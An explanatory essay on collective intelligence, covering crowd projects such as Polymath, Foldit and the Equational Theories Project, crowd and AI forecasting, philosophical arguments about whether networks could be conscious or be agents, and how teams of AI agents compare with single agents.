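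Wikipedia covers far more than any earlier encyclopaedia, but experts have not found it more accurate. In 2005 the journal *Nature* had specialists compare 42 Wikipedia science articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, including four serious ones in each. Britannica disputed the method. Later checks of Wikipedia's medical articles gave conflicting results. In 2014 one group of researchers found that its information on drugs matched pharmacology textbooks 99.7% of the time, while another reported errors in nine out of ten articles on costly diseases.

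Galaxy Zoo's volunteers needed patience more than insight. Kevin Schawinski, one of the astronomers behind the project, had classified 50,000 galaxies himself in a week. At that rate, he would have needed about 19 years to match the volunteers' 50 million classifications. Most of these were repeat classifications of the same galaxies, which let the astronomers measure how much the volunteers agreed.

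DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $40,000 to whoever first found its ten balloons. The winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), promised $2,000 to the person who found a balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on. This gave even people who lived far from any balloon a reason to recruit others. The payments for each balloon could not exceed $4,000, however long the chain of recruiters, so the prize covered all ten.

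Foldit is a computer game in which players fold a protein and the software scores how stable the shape is. Specialists had tried for more than ten years to work out the structure of a protease, an enzyme that a monkey virus needs to reproduce. Players on one team improved each other's models until one was close enough for the scientists to determine the structure using their X-ray data. AI has since taken over much of this work. Since 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of most known proteins.

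### The first Polymath project

All these tasks split into parts that people can work on separately, except the chess match, which the group lost. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes a January 2009 blog post in which the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked about "a problem that does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". Gowers had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and many mathematicians read his blog, so he proposed trying to solve such a problem collaboratively.

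Gowers picked the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which is about a form of noughts and crosses. On the ordinary board, removing the three squares of a diagonal, a third of the total, blocks every line. The theorem is that, on boards of the same width, the share of squares someone must remove to block every line approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows, even if only lines of a special kind count. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof used advanced methods from another field. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, at first only for boards three squares wide.

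Rehmeyer (2010), in *Massively Collaborative Mathematics*, reports that comments had to be short and contain a single idea, and that half-formed ideas were welcome. Barany (2010), in *‘[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, adds that Gowers asked people not to post anything that needed calculations on paper, because he wanted everyone's thinking in the open. He hoped that nobody would have to think very hard, and that the hard thought would come from "a sort of super-mathematician whose brain is distributed" among the participants.

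The mathematicians had a proof within six weeks, and to their surprise it covered boards of any width. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), which appeared under the collective pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath, also gave the first estimate of how many dimensions are enough. The estimate is a tower of 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) that gets taller as the share of squares left on the board gets smaller. A tower of four 2s is 65,536, and a tower of five has almost 20,000 digits.

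A few people did most of the work. According to Rehmeyer, 27 people commented, but the group shrank to about six once it had found a productive approach. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* reports that all six were professional mathematicians and "usual suspects" in the field. Boris Bukh of Cambridge, who made important early contributions, left after a few days because he felt he was duplicating other people's efforts. Keeping up also took a lot of reading. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reported that participants wrote some 800 substantive comments, totalling 170,000 words. Latecomers had to catch up on the earlier discussion, whereas someone joining the chess match could just look at the current position.

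*The Polymath Project* (2011), Justin Cranshaw and Niki Kittur's study of the project's comments, found that people who wrote only a few comments also had a large effect on the proof, and that a contributor's importance did not depend on academic rank. One contributor was a high-school teacher in Arizona.

Gowers had not managed to make his approach work alone, so the group very probably passed the best-member threshold. He thought that having many participants helped mainly by saving time on dead ends. One mathematician may spend weeks on a calculation before seeing why it had to fail, but somebody in a crowd may see the reason at once. However, he and other participants had also worked hard, for hours a day, and he told Rehmeyer that he was no longer sure he believed in the super-brain. Six leading specialists, two of them Fields medallists, might have found the proof by email, but nobody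 ran that comparison.

### Prime gaps, and the projects that stalled

The eighth Polymath project allows a better comparison between collaborative and individual work, because individuals were working on the same problem at the same time. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, but mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70 million.

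Zhang's method uses patterns such as 0, 2, 6, which can be shifted along the number line to give 5, 7, 11 or 11, 13, 17. The pattern 0, 2, 4 is unsuitable because one of any three numbers spaced like this is divisible by 3. Zhang showed that if a suitable pattern has 3.5 million numbers, infinitely many of its shifts contain at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the pattern is wide, and he had a pattern less than 70 million wide. Mathematicians could therefore lower the bound by finding narrower patterns or by making the argument work for patterns with fewer numbers.

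In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had also taken part in the first project, describes how the participants formed five loosely connected groups and worked like a production line. When one group improved an estimate about how primes are distributed, the next used it to find a shorter pattern length, and the last used that to find a new bound. The figures fell daily for several weeks. The resulting paper was 163 pages long at first, and nobody had needed to hold all of it in mind during the research.

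| Bound on the gap | Found by | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang | 2013 |
| 4,680 | Polymath8 | 2013 |
| 600 | James Maynard | 2013 |
| 246 | Polymath8, with Maynard | 2014 |
| 240 | Julia Stadlmann | 2026 |

The project cut Zhang's bound by a factor of about 15,000. Maynard, working alone at the start of his career, then lowered it to 600 with a simpler method that did not need the hardest part of either Zhang's work or the project's. Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently. Maynard joined the group for the next phase, which lowered the bound to 246 in eight months. Twelve years later, Stadlmann's single-author paper *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026) lowered it to 240.

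So the new ideas came mostly from individuals, and the group was extremely good at developing those ideas as far as they would go. A large collaboration can even discourage people from pursuing new ideas. Maynard, for example, had planned to avoid working on anything close to the project so that he wouldn't compete with it, and found his method when he went back to some old notes.

Tao similarly explains in *Strength in numbers* (2014) that the approach suits problems that people can break into parts, many of them solvable with known techniques, and that projects needing "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. The fourth project sought a faster way to find large primes and ended with a modest partial result. The seventh, on how heat spreads in a triangle, stalled, although another researcher later used some of its ideas.

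The fifth project stalled before answering its question, but its work contributed to a later proof. The question came from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and concerned endless lists of +1s and −1s. For any such list, one can keep a running total of every second entry, every third entry, or the entries at any other fixed spacing. Erdős asked whether any list keeps all these totals within a fixed limit. Tao (2015), in *The Erdős discrepancy problem*, proved that no list does. Two of the three ingredients of his proof came from the project, and the third was a recent result of his own.

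ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019) counted 15 further formal projects after the first, which is few for a decade in which every mathematician had the necessary tools. Kittur said in Inverse's *Dream Teams* that the original had been "a bit of a perfect storm". Career concerns were another obstacle. Maynard and another participant, neither of whom had a permanent post, knew that hiring or tenure committees might give them little credit for work under a pseudonym. Everyone's mistakes also stayed online for colleagues to read.

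### The Equational Theories Project

Gowers had a more ambitious fantasy in which people would work only on local questions, nobody would take a global view, and a computer could detect when the proof was complete. Tao came close to this in September 2024 with a project on equations in algebra.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) started with the 4,694 simplest laws that an operation on two things can obey. One is the commutative law, under which combining x with y gives the same result as combining y with x. The project set out to decide, for every pair of laws, whether the first implies the second. Averaging two numbers shows how to refute an implication. The order doesn't matter, so averaging is commutative, but it isn't associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1. The commutative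 law therefore doesn't imply the associative one.

There are 22,028,942 such questions. Someone who checked one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 184 years to check them all. Earlier Polymath projects had relied on people to review each contribution, which was impossible here. Contributors instead had to submit their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so they did not have to trust each other's mathematics. Organisers posted tasks, volunteers claimed them, and software prevented two people from claiming the same one. More than fifty people with very different backgrounds took part.

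The collaborators settled every question by April 2025. About 600,000 needed their own proof in Lean, and the rest followed by simple logic. For example, if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Programs that search for proofs did most of the routine work, while people looked for methods that would settle many questions at once. The general methods all failed on perhaps two dozen cases, the hardest of which took several months. The group also considered the same questions for operations on finite sets and left one problem open, which appears twice because it has a mirror image.

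This clearly passes the best-member threshold. It probably passes the organisation threshold too, since a comparable earlier effort dealt with 60 laws, although nobody seems to have tried anything this large before. Other groups have copied the system for assigning tasks, including one translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a person has to notice if someone writes the wrong statement.

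### Crowd forecasting

In forecasting, by contrast, no one can check an answer until the event happens. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in which university teams predicted world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It gave thousands of volunteers a short training in probability and had many of them work in teams. After the first year it put the most accurate 2%, whom it called superforecasters, in teams of their own.

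The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and pushing the result away from 50%. It pushed the result because people often have different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees a separate piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had seen both would multiply the odds to get 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. If both people had seen the same evidence, 70% would be right and the push would make the forecast worse.

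According to Tetlock, the project beat the tournament's control group, an ordinary crowd average, by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams. He also reported that it outperformed intelligence analysts who could read classified material. If so, it passed the organisation threshold, though much of the analysts' work is secret and hard to compare. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

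AI has quickly caught up with human forecasters. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting site, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

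The cup doesn't prove that AI forecasts better than the best people, because they may not have entered. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results". On ForecastBench, a more systematic test, AI systems had matched superforecasters by July. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts still thought AI was worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. There is little evidence yet about forecasts several years ahead.

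Even if AI systems only matched superforecasters, they would matter because they are cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one start-up provides an AI forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. Some of the best systems use models from several companies to research a question and debate the answer, so a user can get something like a crowd's forecast without recruiting anyone.

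### Cheap checking and small cores

In nearly all the successful projects, checking a contribution took much less work than making it. Foldit's software scored each shape, Lean checked each proof, and a new bound on prime gaps could be compared with the previous one to see whether it was lower. Galaxy Zoo had no right answers to check against, but dozens of people could classify the same picture. For the voters who played against Kasparov, judging a move properly was about as hard as finding it, so most of them had to rely on a few analysts.

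When people have to check the contributions, the crowd can't grow much larger than the checkers can handle. This may explain why a core of six formed around the Hales-Jewett proof, and why Polymath8 had only "a dozen or two active participants". Harder problems seem to need smaller cores. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues) compared the research projects with spin-offs in which many of the same people solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition. The spin-offs always succeeded, while on the research problems fewer people did a larger share of the work.

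The small core of contributors suggests that the Internet often helped by finding the right people rather than by joining many minds into one. Nobody would have thought to hire Foldit's best players to study a virus. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was following the prime-gap work as an observer when he noticed that one part suited his own algorithms. A network that is good at this kind of search puts a better team on a problem than any employer could have picked. This is an advantage over existing organisations, but the team still has the usual human limits.

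### Digital Maoism

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, thought enthusiasm for such projects had gone too far. In his 2006 essay "Digital Maoism", he attacked the belief that a collective is wiser than the individuals in it and should have the last word. He complained that Wikipedia removed the author's voice and context, which help a reader judge a text. But he accepted that crowds are useful when they don't set their own questions, when a simple result such as a price or a number shows how good an answer is, and when individuals control quality.

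Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales replied that he and other prominent Wikipedians held no such belief. Clay Shirky, who writes about the Internet, said that Wikipedia worked because a committed community argued over the text and enforced rules, so it wasn't a hive mind. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler pointed out that people join these projects freely, unlike the subjects of a collectivist state. Kevin Kelly agreed with Lanier that a hive mind needs some direction from the top.

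Wales and Shirky were right about how Wikipedia works, and their description is close to Lanier's own conditions. The later projects also fit his conditions well. Volunteers supplied the answers, but Gowers, DARPA and the scientists behind Foldit chose the questions. This counts against the idea of a network as an independent mind, which would presumably need to decide for itself what to think about.

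### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow since language models

Much of the knowledge in language models comes from online communities, with which the models now compete. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has been harmed most. One group of economists compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. The decline was not limited to duplicates or poor questions.

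Wikipedia has declined less. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, said in October 2025 that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed this partly on search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. The loss of readers may also reduce the number of future editors, though this is harder to measure.

A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot saves time, but the next person can't find that answer, correct it or add to it. If enough people do the same, the public record stops growing on new subjects, where it is most useful to both people and models. Model developers can partly replace it with private conversations and code that a computer can test, but knowledge that used to accumulate in public would then belong to a few companies.

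### AI and open mathematical problems

Polymath is now best compared with an AI system working without a crowd. Early claims about such systems deserved suspicion. In October 2025, for example, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the maintainer of a website listing the problems had missed.

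A year later, the claims are far larger and come with proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately.

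Mathematicians have not confirmed most of this. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification. By late November about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

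Sutherland, the Polymath8 contributor, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some perhaps serious, in those without a Lean proof. If he is right, one AI system has done more on these problems than all the Polymath projects did on theirs, and more than any university department could have done in the time. That would pass the organisation threshold in much of pure mathematics. How impressive the result is also depends on who chose the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of them itself, and OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. A model that can generate good problems would be doing something that Lanier thought crowds should leave to individuals, but it could also select problems it happens to be able to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

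Reading the results is now the slow step. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could not understand the paper. If each manuscript takes a specialist a week, the whole set will take about 15 years of work. A network of mathematicians could divide this work, as the volunteers on the Equational Theories Project did with theirs. Even for results with a Lean proof, they would have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. It is uncertain whether mathematicians will take this on. One group, the Association for Human Mathematics, has called on them to stop working with OpenAI.

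## Whether a network of people and machines could be one mind

Gowers's hope for a mathematician whose brain is spread over many people may have been a figure of speech. Taken literally, the idea that a network could "wake up" might mean that it would be conscious, or that it would be an agent that acts as a unit on its beliefs and goals. Something can have one of these properties without the other, since a newborn baby is presumably conscious but hardly an agent, and a company is arguably an agent but not conscious. A network may not need either property to solve problems at a superhuman level.

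### Block's nation of China

Functionalists believe that a mental state such as pain depends on what causes it and what it causes, not on the material that produces it. If they are right, a network of people could in principle have a mind. In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block argued that this consequence counts against functionalism.

In *The China Brain*, an extract from his paper, Block imagines that the government of China agrees to imitate a human mind for an hour. A long list of rules describes that mind, each giving the next state and the output for one combination of current state and input. A billion people each follow one rule. Radios connect them to each other and to an artificial body, and satellites display a letter for the current state. For example, if the letter is G and the body touches something hot, the person responsible for that combination tells the arm to pull back and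 changes the letter to H. Block thought this system could be functionally equivalent to a person. But in the passage Pautz and Stoljar quote in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, he saw "prima facie doubt" that it would have feelings.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people are far too few. According to *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987), they put the minimum at 10 to the power of 30 million, roughly the number of states that 100 million on-off switches can be in. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a population of that size. Block's example still works if each person does the job of one neuron instead. Then 86 billion people would be enough, about ten times the world's population.

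*Debating Functionalism (Block, Chalmers) (Part One)*, by Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues, discusses David Chalmers's reply, in which someone's neurons are replaced with people one at a time. If the final system were not conscious, the person's experience would either vanish at a single replacement or fade while the person went on insisting that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers found both implausible, so he concluded that the final system would be conscious too. Functionalists can also adopt a narrower view, described in *China brain*, that only certain physical mechanisms can play the role of a mental state, and radio messages may not be among them.

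Even if Chalmers is right, his argument doesn't extend to the Internet. It relies on Block's citizens copying the workings of a brain exactly, and Internet users don't copy a brain at all.

### Schwitzgebel's United States

Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, offers an argument that doesn't require copying a brain. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Schwitzgebel takes them through four steps:

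1. **A conscious being can be in separate pieces.** Imagine an alien squid, as intelligent as a human, whose brain is distributed among a thousand limbs that communicate by light. The limbs can detach and swim away without interrupting its thoughts.
2. **A conscious being can consist of other creatures.** Imagine an alien that looks like a mammoth and appreciates Shakespeare, but has ten million insects in its head and hump instead of neurons.
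3. **A conscious being need not be clever.** Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious.
4. **The United States has the features that materialists think make brains special.** Its members exchange huge amounts of information. It responds to threats, monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau, and states its positions to other countries.

Schwitzgebel supports the last step with a calculation. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. The 300 million Americans each have about 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye, and they mostly look at surroundings that people have shaped. Counting one three-hundredth of this stimulation as communication between people also gives 10¹⁴. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Schwitzgebel chose the fraction and because much of this communication goes one way, as when someone watches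 a film and has no effect on the people who made it.

Chalmers suggested in correspondence, without endorsing the objection, that the country's abilities may come mainly from those of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. If two tiny people steered the mammoth by talking to each other, we wouldn't think their conversation had created a third mind. Schwitzgebel answers that brains also leave most of their work to specialised parts, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two. In a brain, however, no part understands what the whole is doing, whereas a diplomat can understand the policy she announces. The objection would be much weaker if the country regularly solved problems in ways that no person or committee in it had worked out.

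François Kammerer's reply, *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), proposes that a group is not conscious if it functions as it does only because its members have thoughts about the group as a whole. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, objects that this principle looks ad hoc and may not exclude every real group. The principle also makes a group's consciousness depend on details of its members' thoughts.

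Schwitzgebel is unsure whether he has given a reason to believe that a country is conscious or a challenge to materialists to find better criteria. His argument gives less support to the idea that the Internet is conscious. He suggests that humanity as a whole may lack the range of behaviour that the United States has, and the Internet's users make up most of humanity.

### Integrated information theory

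The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory includes a criterion by which the United States would not be conscious. Tononi and Koch (2015) explain in *Consciousness* that, under the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect each other in ways that the parts taken separately can't account for. To measure this, a researcher would work out how the system's present state constrains its possible past and future states, then find the cut through the system that changes those constraints least. The size of that change is called Φ (phi). If signals only travel forward through a network, its Φ is zero, and the theory implies that it has no experience even if it behaves exactly like a person.

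The theory also has an exclusion rule, under which only the system with the highest Φ is conscious when systems overlap. In one of Tononi and Koch's examples, five small systems each have a Φ of 0.19 and the larger system they form has a Φ of 0.03, so only the five small systems are conscious. For the same reason, two people in conversation remain two minds, and 300 million Americans do not form a single mind. Tononi's papers from 2004 to 2009 had excluded only parts of more integrated wholes, which is why Schwitzgebel, in *Why Tononi Should Rethink His Rejection* (2012), had originally read him as committed to group consciousness.

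The rule implies that if the Internet linked people so strongly that the network's Φ exceeded that of each brain, the network would be conscious and its users would not. Koch, in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, compares this to assimilation by the Borg. Schwitzgebel finds this consequence absurd because, in a large and complicated enough election, one extra postal vote could make every voter unconscious without changing anyone's behaviour.

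Tononi and Koch accept a similar jump within a single brain. About 200 million fibres connect the brain's two halves, and they predict that gradually weakening the signals between them would at some point suddenly split one mind into two. Patients do show signs of two minds after surgeons cut these fibres, but this doesn't establish that the change is sudden.

Nobody can calculate Φ for a brain, let alone the Internet. Researchers have instead tested a simpler measure, which is how complex the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse. As of 2015, the measure was high in every conscious person tested and clearly lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. This supports a connection between integration and consciousness but doesn't test the exclusion rule. A direct test would be to join two people's brains with an artificial link and slowly strengthen it. If both people still had separate experiences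 once the pair was more integrated than either brain alone, the rule would be wrong.

### Koch's changing view of the Internet

Christof Koch, who spent years looking for the neural basis of consciousness with Francis Crick, was once much more open to the idea of a conscious Internet. In a 2012 interview with Steve Paulson, reproduced in *The Nature of Consciousness* (2012), he said that the Internet could in principle have conscious states, and might feel sad one day and happy another. Slate's *Will the Internet become self-aware?* (2014), reprinted from 2012, reports his rough estimate that the world's computers had 10¹⁸ transistors, a thousand times the number of synapses in a human brain.

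Such counts are weak evidence about consciousness. As Koch and Tononi later pointed out, the cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose most of it don't report any loss of consciousness.

In 2013 Koch went further and told WIRED that in his view "it feels like something to be the internet". In the same interview he denied that America is conscious, because people interact with each other far less than the cells in a brain do. That reasoning should also have ruled out a conscious Internet, since the transistors in one computer interact far more with each other than with those in another.

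Koch came to focus on how components are wired rather than how many there are. By 2015 he and Tononi suspected that even a single digital computer would break down into many tiny systems of low Φ, because each transistor connects to so few others. Koch's book *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019) denies that conventional computers running software are conscious, which makes a conscious Internet built from them unlikely on his view.

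In 2012 Koch had also suggested that one sign of a waking Internet would be regular autonomous behaviour that nobody had programmed and that didn't come from a bug, a virus or a botnet. Such behaviour would be better evidence of agency. It wouldn't show consciousness under integrated information theory, because a system with a Φ of zero can behave the same way.

### What a global workspace would require

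In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that work unconsciously and compete for a small shared workspace. In this theory, information that enters the workspace becomes conscious because it is available to all the other processes. When you hear a crash at night, for instance, memory, planning and speech can all work on the same sound.

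A conscious network would therefore need a bottleneck that admits only a few items at a time and a way to broadcast them to nearly all its specialists. The Internet can broadcast but has no bottleneck, since billions of people are looking at different things. News of a great disaster comes closest to focusing their attention on one thing, but most users soon return to their own affairs. The first Polymath project, in which a handful of mathematicians followed one stream of comments, fits the theory better than the whole Internet.

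Meeting these conditions might still not be enough, because Baars developed his theory to explain human consciousness. Evidence that a workspace predicts consciousness in animals with very different nervous systems would make it more reasonable to apply the theory to networks. The theory is not yet secure even for humans. A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, which supporters of both theories helped to design, challenged important predictions of each.

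### Group agents and the discursive dilemma

Agency is easier to investigate because it shows in what a group does. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that represents the world, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve them. An agent must also be reasonably consistent, and a group can easily be inconsistent even if each of its members is consistent.

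Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Does the defendant owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This is the discursive dilemma: each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition the same way.

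Real groups give up one of these conditions. If the court votes only on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, the defendant pays even though two of the three judges think he shouldn't. List and Pettit take such cases to show that a group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think on the same question, so it makes sense to treat the group as an agent in its own right. They don't infer that the group has feelings. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List is too quick to reject group consciousness using integrated information theory, because groups could in principle integrate enough information.

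Unlike courts and firms, the Internet as a whole has no procedures for reaching a position, recording it or correcting contradictions. It contains every common opinion about vaccines, for example, and nothing requires its users to agree on one. Its technical standards bodies do make collective decisions, but mostly about how computers exchange data. Some online communities are much closer to being agents, such as Wikipedia's editors, who have rules for settling disputes.

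A network might become consistent without a committee. In a prediction market, if a bet that two events will both happen costs more than a bet on one of them, traders can make a guaranteed profit by selling the first bet and buying the second, and their trades correct the prices. The market then has something like consistent beliefs, but it doesn't have goals.

To show that the Internet was an agent, researchers would need to find it pursuing a goal that no person or organisation had set. It would also need to find new means when researchers blocked the old ones, and to keep pursuing the goal after the users involved had been replaced.

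### Corporations as superhuman intelligences

Large firms are the best candidates for superhuman agents that already exist, and Hanson counts them among today's superintelligences. They have goals and outlast their founders. But the best firms help set the organisation threshold, so calling them "superhuman" means only that they outperform individuals.

The usual reply is that a firm is limited by the quality of its best thinkers and by slow communication. A company with 100,000 employees could send its best chess player to a tournament, but the other 99,999 would add little. Communication is slow because colleagues have no link comparable to the 200 million fibres that connect the halves of a brain. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so an engineer would need ten hours to read a 90,000-word manual aloud to a colleague.

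Even if this reply is right, firms are still far ahead of their best employees on work that can be divided. Researchers could measure how much the limits matter by giving firms and their best employees the same unfamiliar problems, with the same tools and plenty of time. If the reply is right, the firms' advantage should shrink as the problems become harder to divide.

A network can perform a particular task at a superhuman level without being conscious or having goals of its own. The Equational Theories Project answered 22 million questions that Tao had chosen, and its success gives no reason to think the group had experiences. Good's intelligence explosion requires more, because something has to keep finding and making the next improvement. A single agent could do this, but so could rival companies that sell each other better tools. Chip makers, for example, have long used computers to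 design chips for faster computers, though no single agent directs the industry.

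## Teams and societies of AI agents

Networks of AI agents, unlike the human networks Vinge wrote about, are not limited by the number of people. A company with enough computers can run thousands of copies of an agent, and each copy can read a long manual in seconds. Such networks might therefore do what Vinge expected of connected people. So far, teams of agents have clearly beaten single agents on some tasks that split into separate parts. On most other tasks researchers have tested, one agent with the same computing budget does about as well or better.

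### How developers organise a team

Most teams follow one of four designs. In a lead-and-workers system, one agent divides the task, gives each worker a part and combines the results. In voting, several agents answer the same question separately, and an ordinary program picks the most common answer. In debate, the agents also read each other's answers and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds. In open exchange, agents message each other or post on a shared board whenever they choose, and no lead agent assigns the work.

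Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead-and-workers system that searches the web. One of its test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The system handles such a question in five steps:

1. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it separately, because the system cuts off the lead's working text beyond 200,000 tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.
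2. The lead creates workers and gives each an objective, a format for its answer, advice on sources and a boundary. With 70 companies and ten workers, for example, each worker might take seven companies.
3. Each worker searches, judges what it has found, searches again and sends back the names.
4. The lead checks for gaps and creates more workers if it needs them.
5. Another agent matches each claim to a source, and the user gets the finished list.

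A single agent failed on this question because it searched slowly, one step at a time. The workers save time and spare the lead from reading everything. If ten workers each read 100,000 tokens of web pages and each send back 500, the lead reads 5,000 tokens instead of a million.

Anthropic's engineers had to teach the lead agent how to delegate. Early versions created 50 workers for simple questions. When the lead asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage" without details, one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers then added rules to the lead's instructions, such as using one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

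On Anthropic's own research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. But teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic doesn't report giving the single agent an equal budget. It also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The team's advantage may therefore come largely from using more tokens, though a single agent can't always make use of a larger budget because it can only handle a limited amount of text at once.

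### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) controlled the comparison more tightly in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, both as single agents and in four team designs, for a total of 260 combinations. Every agent had the same tools and instructions, and each team shared roughly as many steps as a single agent was allowed. In one team design, the workers were independent and the system simply joined their answers together. The others were lead and workers, debate, and a hybrid in which the workers could also message each other.

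| Task | Single agent's score | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9% (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | Above 45% for most models | −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | Not given here | −19% (lead and workers), +2% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

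In financial analysis, where agents could look into news and company filings at the same time, a lead agent with workers did best and raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the list of available materials to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third job was necessary. The messages between them used up part of the budget. Human groups also have trouble with long chains of reasoning.

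Kim and colleagues report that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a lead agent. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

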